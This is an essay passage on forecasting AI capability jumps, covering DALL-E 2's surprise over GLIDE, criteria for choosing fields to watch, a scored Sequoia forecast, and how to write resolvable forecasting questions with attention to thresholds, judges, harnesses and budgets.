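Ramesh and colleagues later ran similar tests of DALL-E 2 against GLIDE and also had people compare two grids of pictures for variety. The last row of the table gives the figures from OpenAI's public page on DALL-E 2.

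| Comparison | More realistic | Better match to caption | More varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLIDE preferred to DALL-E | 87% | 69% | – |
| DALL-E 2 preferred to GLIDE | 48.9% | 45.3% | 70.5% |
| DALL-E 2 preferred to DALL-E | 88.8% | 71.7% | – |

The margins of error in the middle row are about three percentage points, so DALL-E 2 tied with GLIDE on realism and was slightly worse at matching captions. The other two rows fit this, since both systems beat the first DALL-E by about the same amount. By these tests, GLIDE had already achieved almost all of the gain in realism made between January 2021 and April 2022.

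DALL-E 2 did improve on GLIDE in other ways. Its pictures were more varied and had 16 times as many pixels (1,024 on each side instead of 256). The researchers also selected the paper's showpiece pictures, which came from a "production version" of the system. If that version was better than the one they tested, the public saw a larger improvement than the table shows.

### What forecasters had asked

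No surviving Metaculus page shows a probability from before April 2022 for anything like DALL-E 2. The closest question in subject, from Metaculus (2021), asked when credible sources would report a system like DALL-E but much bigger. It opened on 27 May 2021. Its web address mentions 50 billion parameters, so it seems to have been about size. It was still open in July 2025, long after DALL-E 2, with a median date of December 2024.

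Forecasting questions about model size tracked the wrong variable. GLIDE was much smaller than DALL-E and much better, so someone could have forecast the size of image models perfectly and still missed the change in quality. Questions about size were popular at the time. Metaculus' *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao* (2022) opened three weeks before DALL-E 2. A parameter count is at least easy to verify, and nobody had a similarly simple measure of picture quality.

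The other candidate is AABoyles' stand-in, the question about *Shonen Jump* crediting a computer program as an artist. An older copy of Metaculus' *When will a computer program be credited as an artist* shows a median of December 2026, and by July 2026 Metaculus showed October 2029. Neither value dates from before DALL-E 2. The forecast moved almost three years later even though image generators were improving, presumably because forecasters had learned something about publishers.

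Forecasting questions also tended to come after the demonstrations. The question about a bigger DALL-E came after DALL-E, and Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) opened about seven weeks after DALL-E 2. These are only two examples, but they fit the idea that people seldom ask about a capability until they've seen something like it.

### Possible reasons for the surprise

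**Nobody had a good measure to extrapolate.** The standard score, FID, was misleading. It was usually calculated by comparing generated pictures with photographs from a collection called MS-COCO, and lower is better. The best systems improved from 35.49 in 2017 to 9.33 in January 2021, the same month in which DALL-E appeared with a score of about 28. A forecaster who plotted these numbers would have taken DALL-E for a setback. Even DALL-E 2, at 10.39, was behind the system that had scored 9.33. The older systems had an advantage because they had trained on MS-COCO itself, unlike DALL-E and DALL-E 2, which could draw many things that the collection doesn't contain.

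Even for a single system, the setting with the best FID may not be the one people prefer. GLIDE got its best FID with guidance set at 1.5, but Nichol and colleagues used 3.0 for the pictures they showed human judges, after testing which setting people preferred. Preference tests avoid this problem, but they only compare systems with each other, so a model could win 87% of comparisons with last year's model and still produce pictures an illustrator couldn't use.

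The lack of a good measure is a strong reason why nobody had drawn a trend line to GLIDE. It explains less of the surprise at DALL-E 2 in April 2022, because by then anyone could have read GLIDE's results and looked at its pictures.

**Only specialists read the papers.** This explanation is more convincing for the last few months before DALL-E 2, although the GLIDE paper was free to read and described most of what became DALL-E 2's decoder. But specialists were surprised too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that diffusion was a breakthrough "that most of us working in the area did not see". Ramesh said he had expected DALL-E 2 to be just an update, and was surprised that people already found it useful. Both were speaking in January 2023, but hindsight bias makes people less likely to admit surprise, so their accounts deserve more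 trust than claims of foresight.

In the same article, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, recalled telling a journalist in 2016 that in a few years AI would produce any image you described. He may well have said this, and DALL-E 2's release six years later reasonably fits "a few years". But without the dated interview or a probability, it's hard to give him much credit as a forecaster.

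**Attention followed public demonstrations.** GLIDE and DALL-E 2 are about the best natural experiment we have on this point. OpenAI made both, with overlapping teams, and people judged their pictures equally realistic. But OpenAI released only a small version of GLIDE, with 300 million parameters instead of 3.5 billion, and removed pictures of people from its training data. On realism, the full model would beat a model as small as the public one about 65% of the time, even if the small model were trained on unfiltered data. Someone who tried the public GLIDE would therefore have underestimated what OpenAI could do. In April 2022, Crowson and colleagues claimed that their training-free method gave better pictures than GLIDE, presumably after comparing it with the public version.

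Soon afterwards, the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that most people saw image generation go "overnight" from funny blobs of texture to something that could replace a hired illustrator. He thought people judged AI by whatever free product they had used, such as an old version of Google Translate, at a time when the gap between the average system and the best was unusually wide. He also thought the pandemic had distracted them.

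DALL-E 2's pictures were larger and more varied as well as better publicised, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of publicity. Still, publicity seems the best explanation of why observers were astonished in April and not in December.

People expected creative work to be automated last. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and then "maybe someday" creative work. Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, counts Altman among those who misjudged this in 2014.

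Survey evidence only partly supports Altman. Respondents to the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049, which is the order Altman describes. But they expected surgery, which is partly physical, to take even longer, until 2053. The expectation that creative work would be automated late may explain why few people thought to write a question about illustration before 2021. By then DALL-E had already drawn a radish in a tutu walking a dog, so that expectation can't explain much after 2021.

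### Who was less surprised

Gwern, the best-documented case, was already treating DALL-E and CLIP in January 2021 as the latest in an accelerating run of milestones. In *January 2021 News* (2021), he counted 3,045 days since the image-recognition results of 2012, 249 since GPT-3 and 27 since DALL-E and CLIP, and added "Spring is coming". In *March 2021 News* (2021), he called DALL-E, CLIP and GPT-3 major breakthroughs. The subtitle of his *May 2021 Gwern.net Newsletter* (2021) mentions diffusion models, in the same month that Dhariwal and Nichol published their method.

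Gwern's main reason was the scaling hypothesis, the view that neural networks keep gaining abilities as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. (The day counts are weak evidence, since recent milestones always look closer together before people forget the minor ones.) The hypothesis was a good reason to expect better pictures soon, but it was less useful for predicting which method would produce them. In 2022 Gwern wrote that no one had expected diffusion to become the dominant method, and that he hadn't seen anyone try to explain afterwards why they should have.

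Nichol and colleagues' ratings allow a rough check of how much scale contributed. They tested networks of two sizes, with and without guidance.

| GLIDE network | Realism, no guidance | Realism, with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million parameters | −131.8 | 28.2 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | −23.9 | 133.0 |

Making the network nearly twelve times larger added a little over 100 Elo points. Guidance added about 160 at either size, so the small network with guidance beat the large one without it. Scale clearly mattered, and both networks may have needed a lot of data to work at all, but a forecaster who considered only scale would have missed the larger gain. Gwern's expectations were in the right direction, but he didn't publish a probability for any particular system, so we can't calculate how many bits of surprise he avoided.

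### The difference a contest makes

CASP has regular dates, a fixed scale and independent assessors, so AlQuraishi could check his 2018 forecast in 2020, and DeepMind couldn't choose a flattering comparison.

In image generation, developers chose the rival systems for comparison, the captions, the settings and the announcement date. Observers had no deadline to prompt a forecast and no threshold for judging the problem solved. Google introduced a set of test prompts called DrawBench with Imagen in May 2022, but DALL-E 2 had already surprised observers by then.

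Even without a contest, outsiders could see GLIDE's pictures and win rates in a public paper months before DALL-E 2, whereas they couldn't see AlphaFold 2's accuracy until the assessors had scored it. A reader of that paper could have given a high probability to OpenAI producing convincing pictures in 2022. But with no contest to draw attention to the paper, they would have had to notice it themselves and then judge the pictures by eye.

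## Choosing which fields to watch

The GLIDE paper was public for months before DALL-E 2, but nobody can read every paper, so a forecaster has to choose a few fields to watch closely, ideally before anything remarkable happens in them. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has published the criteria he uses to pick problems. Those criteria suit protein structure very well, but not image generation, which needs separate criteria.

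### Hassabis's conditions

A slide in Hassabis's Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), lists what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive number of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a neural network learns from the data which combinations are plausible. The program then searches only those, using the objective to tell better ones from worse. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, for example, but DeepMind's AlphaGo needed to consider only the most promising lines of play.

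Hassabis gave both accounts after AlphaFold 2 had succeeded, so he may have fitted the conditions to the result. An undated interview with the Academy of Achievement suggests he didn't. In it he mentions a goal to optimise, a "massive combinatorial space" and more data than a person could take in. He was probably speaking before AlphaFold 2, because he calls AlphaGo and AlphaZero "our new systems", and DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in December 2017. His scientific example was the search for drugs, which still hasn't had a jump like the one in protein structure.

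DeepMind's successes aren't a fair test of these conditions, because the company mostly works on problems that meet them. But the conditions do help predict where a rich and capable team is likely to go next. Hassabis also looks for what he calls "root node" problems, whose solution would open up new branches of research. This affects who tries to solve a problem, though not whether it can be solved.

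### Protein structure

Proteins easily meet the condition about the size of the search space. Hassabis estimates that a typical protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes. A computer checking a billion billion of them per second would need about 10^282 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

A protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, so a program could in principle search for that shape. It could also try to match the structure measured in a laboratory. DeepMind and CASP both used this second objective, which is much easier to calculate reliably.

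The data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of measured structures. Hassabis puts its size at about 170,000 structures in his lecture and about 150,000 in the later conversation. The collection keeps growing, and he doesn't date either count. He describes this as "just about enough", but DeepMind also supplemented it. In the Scientific American interview *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he describes getting an early AlphaFold 2 to predict many more structures and estimate its confidence in each. Confident predictions could then serve as extra training examples.

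Nobody could have known beforehand that 150,000 structures would be enough. AlQuraishi knew the size of the collection in 2018 and still thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. The search space and the objective were the same throughout the decade when CASP scores hardly changed. Hassabis's conditions therefore help identify the field, but they are of very little use for predicting the year.

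In *How to Spot High-Impact Technologies*, an undated letter to readers, the machine-learning researcher and investor Andrew Ng suggests questions that bear more directly on timing. He asks whether a method improves with 10 or 100 times more computing power, whether it improves with more data, and whether the existing data still hold information that current algorithms don't extract. The last question mattered most for proteins, because the leading programs before AlphaFold 2 summarised the aligned sequences and then discarded them. Ng adds that if people can do a task, the data available to them must contain enough information to do it. People can't tell how a protein folds by looking at its sequence, but many proteins fold by themselves within milliseconds, which is good evidence that the sequence largely determines the shape.

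### A second list for generated media

Image generation also has a vast space of possibilities. A colour picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high contains 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^29,592 such pictures. Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI* puts the number of possible drug molecules at 10^60. If the size of the space measured difficulty, drug design would have been solved long before image generation. Once a space is too large to search by brute force, knowing how large it is hardly helps a forecaster.

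Image generation does not meet the condition of having a clear objective. No formula scores how good a picture is, and FID, the usual substitute, gave the wrong ranking when the first DALL-E appeared. GLIDE and DALL-E 2 were trained to reduce their error in predicting noise, but that error doesn't measure whether a picture is good. The quality came from the training examples, which people had made, chosen to publish and captioned.

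The first condition for generated media is paired data, meaning many examples of the product with descriptions attached. Images easily met this condition, as CLIP's 400 million captioned pictures show. Second, a method that works on a similar problem should carry over, as diffusion did when researchers extended it from generating pictures by category to generating them from free-form captions. Third, the computing power needed to run the models should be falling. Within a year of GLIDE's publication, people could run Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

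The computation required also helps explain why video came after pictures. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, so it might take about 120 times as much computation as one picture. A chart in The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) shows training computation doubling roughly every six months after deep learning took off. At that rate, a 120-fold increase would take about seven doublings, or three and a half years. The actual wait should be shorter, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a network can compress them together.

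### Ranking the fields

With both lists, a forecaster can rank fields as follows.

1. Name a task instead of a discipline. "Predict a protein's shape from its sequence" is specific enough to mark, but "biology" isn't.
2. Choose the list. If a computer can check an answer, use Hassabis's conditions. If quality is a matter of taste but people have produced millions of examples, use the conditions for generated media.
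3. Give each condition 2 if the field meets it, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Write down the evidence and the date.
4. Rank the fields by their lowest mark, and use the total to break ties.
5. Find out who is working on the weakest condition, and mark the field again when they publish.

The lowest mark matters more than the total because strength in one condition can't make up for the lack of another. A field with a huge search space, a perfect objective and no data or simulator would score 4 out of 6, but a network would have nothing to learn from. Choosing the right list also matters. In 2021, image generation would have scored 0 for its objective on Hassabis's list and ranked at the bottom, while its lowest mark on the other list would have been a 1 for cost.

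### Systems announced since 2022

The table applies this to five later systems. The results are the developers' own.

| Task | System | Date | Result | Weakest condition beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video from text | Make-A-Video (Meta) | September 2022 | Silent clips a few seconds long | Cost |
| Ten-day weather forecasts | GraphCast (DeepMind) | December 2022 | More accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures | None clearly weak |
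| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof, with AlphaGeometry 2 (DeepMind) | July 2024 | 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal | Data |
| Finding better algorithms | AlphaEvolve (DeepMind) | May 2025 | Multiplied 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 steps instead of 49 | Data |
| Effects of DNA changes | AlphaGenome (DeepMind) | June 2025 | Matched or beat the best rival models in 24 of 26 tests | Objective |

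Weather is the clearest success for Hassabis's list. DeepMind had about four decades of detailed weather records, and anyone can score a forecast against the weather that follows. But GraphCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the last two, six hours at a time, without searching a space of possible atmospheres. The condition about a vast space excludes problems that ordinary computation can already solve.

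AlphaProof had few human-written proofs to learn from in the formal language it uses. But a program can check any formal proof, so AlphaProof could attempt problems and learn from the attempts that passed, with the checker in effect serving as a simulator. AlphaProof still needed up to three days for some problems, while human contestants get nine hours for all six. Hassabis reports that a later model, Gemini Deep Think, reached the gold-medal standard.

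AlphaEvolve works in a similar way. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go back to the model for more changes. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, stresses the test most. According to Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, AI has the greatest impact where evaluation is "objective, rapid, and scalable". Faster tests allow many more attempts. A thousand computers running a one-second test can try 86 million ideas a day, whereas a laboratory that tests a thousand samples every two weeks gets through 26,000 in a year.

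AlphaGenome was a real advance, but few people outside genetics noticed it. It predicts many separate laboratory measurements, and geneticists have no single score at which they would call the problem solved. A field can meet most of the conditions and improve steadily without producing anything as striking as AlphaFold 2.

Video fits the list for generated media. Meta and Google both had text-to-video systems in 2022, and *Advancements in Generative AI* (2023) lists Runway's Gen-2 as following in 2023. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in a version updated to 2026, describes progress from short, inconsistent clips to coherent sequences of shots with matching sound. The survey's praise deserves some caution because of how it was put together, but it cites a public leaderboard with over 246,000 votes on 37 models by March 2026. Google's Veo 3.1 led with a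 rating of 1386 in December 2025, though the votes, like the preference tests on GLIDE, only rank models against each other.

These five cases are weaker evidence than they look. The fields were scored after the results were known, when it is easy to find that a field was ready, and four of the systems come from the company whose criteria are being tested. Fields that seemed promising and then moved slowly are a harder test of those criteria.

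### Fields that moved more slowly

Ng admits that in the mid-2000s he expected mobile manipulation, in which robots move around and handle objects, to succeed sooner than it did. His own rule about human ability would have made this mistake more likely. People load dishwashers easily, so they must have the information the task requires, but we can't infer from that how long engineers will take to build robots that match them.

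Robots were mainly short of paired data. A robot needs data that links what its cameras record to what its motors do, and people don't routinely upload that as they do captioned photographs. In October 2023 a large collaboration called Open X-Embodiment pooled over a million recorded robot movements from 22 kinds of robot. CLIP had trained on 400 times as many examples two years earlier. Simulators help with walking but are less reliable for contact with soft or slippery things.

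This may be changing. Radical Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, marked its own prediction of scaling laws in robotics as correct. Its main evidence was a blog post in which the company Generalist AI showed its models improving predictably with more data and computation. Both firms have an interest in the result, and predictable improvement can still be slow. If the error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data.

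In materials science, the problem was that the objective didn't capture what people want from a material. DeepMind announced in November 2023 that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which 380,000 were the most stable. GNoME optimised calculated stability, which a computer can check, but people want new, useful materials that a chemist can make. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that met all three requirements. Some contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical.

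A related claim had similar problems. An automated laboratory at Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought that roughly two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds, with their atoms arranged less regularly than predicted. The automatic analysis was objective and fast, but it wasn't the "trustworthy function evaluator" that Kohli asks for. A forecaster who gave materials discovery full marks for a clear objective would have been relying on calculated stability, which doesn't show that a material is useful.

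Cell simulation is an even weaker candidate. Hassabis has wanted a virtual cell for over twenty years, but says it will take much more than AlphaFold 3. That system models interactions between pairs of molecules, while a cell contains cascades of interactions among many molecules at once. He suggests modelling a single pathway next, and then perhaps a yeast cell.

In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested whether deep learning could predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter particular genes. For pairs of genes, none of the deep-learning models beat a simple baseline that added up the effects of altering each gene alone, although several had trained on data from millions of cells. The usual measurements destroy the cell, so they can't record what it does next. Ng's warning that the information has to be in the data may apply here, though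 better measurements could supply what is missing.

### Sequoia's forecast, scored

In September 2022 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay on what would follow text and image generation, with a timeline for each kind of output. The original wording survives in *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?* (Huang and Grady, 2022), a copy on a Chinese website dated 28 September. The essay is a good test because Huang and Grady wrote it after DALL-E 2 but before the first well-known video systems.

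| Output | What Sequoia expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First general video and 3D models | "In the next 1-2 years" | Several appeared within about four months |
| Text, code and images | By 2030, AI largely replaces or thoroughly complements human work | Too loosely worded to fail |
| Code at the level of an intern, speech that sounds human | Nearly a decade | Sequoia claimed both within a year |
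| Hollywood-quality video | Nearly a decade | Claimed within a year, on thin evidence |
| Complex, animatable game scenes from plain language | "Probably a long way off" | Playable worlds by 2025, but not editable models |

The forecast for video and 3D was out of date almost immediately. Google researchers published DreamFusion, which makes 3D objects from text, in the same month as the essay. By January 2023, *ChatGPT is not all you need* (Gozalo-Brizuela and Garrido-Merchán, 2023) had listed it alongside the video model Phenaki. Huang and Grady gave no probabilities, so the size of the surprise depends on what they meant. They were right if "1-2 years" meant "within two years", but if they put only a 10% chance on anything sooner than a year, the surprise was 3.3 bits.

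Sequoia Capital later changed this passage of *Generative AI*. The version now on its website describes video and 3D models as "coming up the curve quickly", with research organisations releasing them "as we speak". Forecasts on websites need a dated copy, because anyone who scored the current page would credit the firm with seeing something it had originally placed a year or two away.

The 2030 entry comes from The Decoder's description of the chart, on which Sequoia called everything from 2025 onwards "just a guess". The entry seems hard to prove wrong because "complements" covers so much. Sequoia's essay also reported that GitHub Copilot was already writing nearly 40% of the code in projects that used it.

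The "nearly a decade" figures come from the firm's review a year later, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act Two*, which puts the speed of progress first among the things it got wrong. This is a creditable admission, but investors in AI also benefit from saying that the future has arrived. Sequoia's evidence on video was a festival of AI films run by Runway, and the quality that the automated survey calls cinematic came in 2025 and 2026. That is still three or four years after the forecast, instead of nearly ten. (The firm has kept up the theme, telling founders in Sequoia Capital's *2026* that their dreams for 2030 had just become possible.)

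In 2022, David Holz, who runs the image-generation company Midjourney, told people to expect output at 30 frames per second in as little as two years and game consoles that generate entire worlds in ten. DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, and subscribers in the United States got access in January 2026. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that it generates playable worlds from text at 24 frames per second and keeps them consistent for several minutes. Genie 3 doesn't run on a console, but it achieved much of what Holz expected in ten years in only three.

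Sequoia mostly got the order right. It put text first, then code and images, then video and 3D, which matches how much paired data each had and how much each cost to generate. It got the dates wrong, nearly always by setting them too late.

### Candidates in late 2026

The final table ranks six tasks. The marks are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably change most of them by one. Mathematics would have ranked near the top in 2023, but its jump has already happened. Interactive worlds are marked on paired data, a transferable method and falling cost, and the other tasks on the search space, the objective, and data or a simulator. Interactive worlds are listed first among the tasks they tie with because companies are already selling them.

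| Task | Marks | What is in place | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | 2, 2, 1 | Kohli counts it among the fields with good automatic evaluation | Fast simulations that reliably match the finished chip, and access to companies' private designs |
| Interactive worlds from text | 1, 2, 1 | Methods from video generation, and products such as Genie 3 | Worlds that last longer than minutes, and recordings that pair video with a player's actions |
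| Robot manipulation | 2, 1, 1 | Growing collections of robot data, and early signs of scaling | Far more varied data, and quick tests outside the laboratory |
| Useful new materials | 2, 1, 1 | Fast calculations of stability | A fast, trustworthy test of whether chemists can make a compound and use it |
| Drug design | 2, 0, 1 | AlphaFold 3's predictions of how molecules interact | Any quick measure of whether a drug is safe and works in people |
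| Whole-cell simulation | 2, 0, 1 | Snapshots of gene activity in millions of cells | Records of cells over time, and an agreed score for a faithful simulation |

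## Writing questions that a future system can settle

Robot manipulation may be the right field to watch, but a forecast that "robots will handle objects much better" is too vague to score. A forecaster needs a question that a future system could settle. The question has to specify the kind of event, a threshold, a deadline, who will judge the result, what harness and budget the system may use, and what happens if the test changes or disappears.

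### The kind of event

A question can be about a test score, the first time a system does some task, a release, or an effect on the wider world. Effects usually matter most, but they depend on more than technology, as the *Shonen Jump* question did, and they are hard to define. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling, or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide.

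Releases are easier to check but often happen in stages. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. Waymo could put out a press release, get a testing permit and carry a paying passenger, with months between each step.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. Questions about scores pass most easily, but the score still has to be fully specified.

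### A bet about five pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to put the right properties on the right objects within three years. DALL-E 2 was bad at this. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of the errors. Vitor thought that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence.

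They agreed to give five prompts, all of which DALL-E 2 failed, to the best image generator available on 1 June 2025. Alexander would choose the generator, and it would make ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt would count if at least one of its ten pictures was right in every detail, and Alexander needed three of the five to win. Gwern would judge any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got three of the five prompts right. Surge AI, a data-labeling and model-evaluation company, showed the pictures to ten of its raters, who clearly accepted those for only one prompt. Alexander withdrew his claim. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, later tested newer systems and reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that DALL-E 3 got two prompts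 right and Midjourney none, which prediction markets had considered unlikely. GPT-4o got all five right on 1 June 2025, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

| Style and scene | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in its mouth | No | No | 0 of 10 | Yes |
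| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | Raters split 5–5 | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | 2 of 10 | Yes |

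### The threshold and the deadline

Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test lenient, even though a picture had to be "right in every detail" to count. Suppose a generator gets each prompt right in one picture out of ten. Its chance of at least one success in ten pictures is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and its chance of succeeding on at least three of five prompts is 77%. With only one picture per prompt, the same generator would pass less than 1% of the time. Google's Parti, which Alexander also tried in 2022, got two prompts right within ten pictures and a third on the eleventh.

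A question about whether a system can ever do something should allow many attempts. If the forecaster cares about reliable performance, the threshold should be a success rate, such as eight pictures in ten. Alexander himself wrote in 2025 that the judges seemed right to reject the earlier models, which got some pictures right by coincidence. GPT-4o, he wrote, got each one right on the first try.

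The bet had a single test date, which made it simple to run and left little room for dispute. But the result shows only that the ability arrived at some point in three years, and by Alexander's own count Google's Imagen 3 had already managed three prompts in December 2024. To measure how surprising the timing was, a forecaster should put several deadlines on the same question. Someone who gave a 30% chance of success by the end of 2024 and 60% by June 2025 gave 30% to the months between, so success in those months would carry 1.7 bits of surprise.

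### The judges

In September 2022 Alexander was judging a bet that he stood to win. Imagen didn't generate images of people, so he replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He then excused the robot farmer's weak resemblance to a farmer because the original bet hadn't required a robot. He later described the substitution as agreed, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* he relays Vitor's complaint that Alexander had changed the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and made it again without consulting Vitor. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised.

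Surge's raters had no stake in the result, but they had trouble with the wording. Some couldn't tell whether the cat or the person should be wearing the top hat, and they disagreed about whether a globe on the llama's rump counted as a bell on its tail. Surge also ran a better check, asking people to describe the pictures without seeing the prompts, since judges who know that a fox should be wearing lipstick may see lipstick where others wouldn't. None of the published descriptions of Imagen's fox mentioned lipstick, and in the 2024 test one person described DALL-E 3's closest attempt as a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth.

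### What the pictures measured

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but thought the bet showed very little. He objected in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* to the claim that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer can always fix a known failure with extra examples. Marcus asked GPT-4o for an image of five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row.

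Alexander replied that his essay had already admitted failures on more complicated prompts, which he attributed to something like the limit on how much a person can remember after hearing a description once. He also said GPT-4o succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, which is a good answer to the charge of memorisation. Marcus's own test supports it, since GPT-4o got one of his prompts right, in which a nightclubbing scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But Marcus is right that five prompts can't establish mastery, and Vitor's original doubt was about truly solving the problem, which is broader than what he and Alexander bet on.

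Both objections have a cheap remedy. The bettors could have agreed on a template with slots for a style, a person, a place, an animal and an object, and drawn the words at random on the day. Ten styles and twenty options for each of the other slots give 1.6 million prompts, too many for a developer to fix one by one. Adding slots until the system fails would also show how much complexity it can handle. (Marcus offered a new bet, that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but "easy" needs the same treatment. He could specify, say, three failures within an hour.)

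### The harness and the budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. It scores higher if it needs fewer actions relative to people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's organisers published two sets of results on the same day. The table shows selected results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000.

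| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The main difference is memory. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI had argued for these settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At that time, the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

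The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use them, so neither gives the one true score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a sensible rule from François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the developer reports them along with the cost.

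News outlets, including TNW itself, missed this distinction, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. They compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in OpenAI's launch post also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% later in the live post. A question that relies on a developer's page should therefore specify the page and the time.

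In April 2026 a user of Manifold, a prediction market, realised that he hadn't specified whether models with added software would count in his question *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, and he asked traders for suggestions. Astra later reached 50% with both of ARC Prize's harnesses, but if the threshold had been 70%, the answer would have depended on which harness counted.

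Budgets cause similar disputes. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC benchmark using 172 times the computation of its lower-compute setting, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. A trader in Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* argued that the question should resolve No even though o3 had passed 85%, because it cost far more than the rules allowed. Copying an organiser's budget rule may not help. ARC Prize's policy is to spend at most $10,000 per run, yet every published Astra run cost more than $17,000.

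### When the test changes or disappears

The Winograd contest on ambiguous pronouns ran in 2016. Its organisers offered it again for 2018, but the second contest never took place. On Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), the community had given significant progress a 33% chance, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. Anthony's follow-up, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (2018), also resolved as Ambiguous, with a community forecast of 88.7. Yet *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, dates the success of large language models on Winograd sentences to 2019, and one system passed 90% on an older collection that November. Naming that collection as a fallback would have allowed the second question to be resolved, although public sentences are easier to train on than a contest's secret ones.

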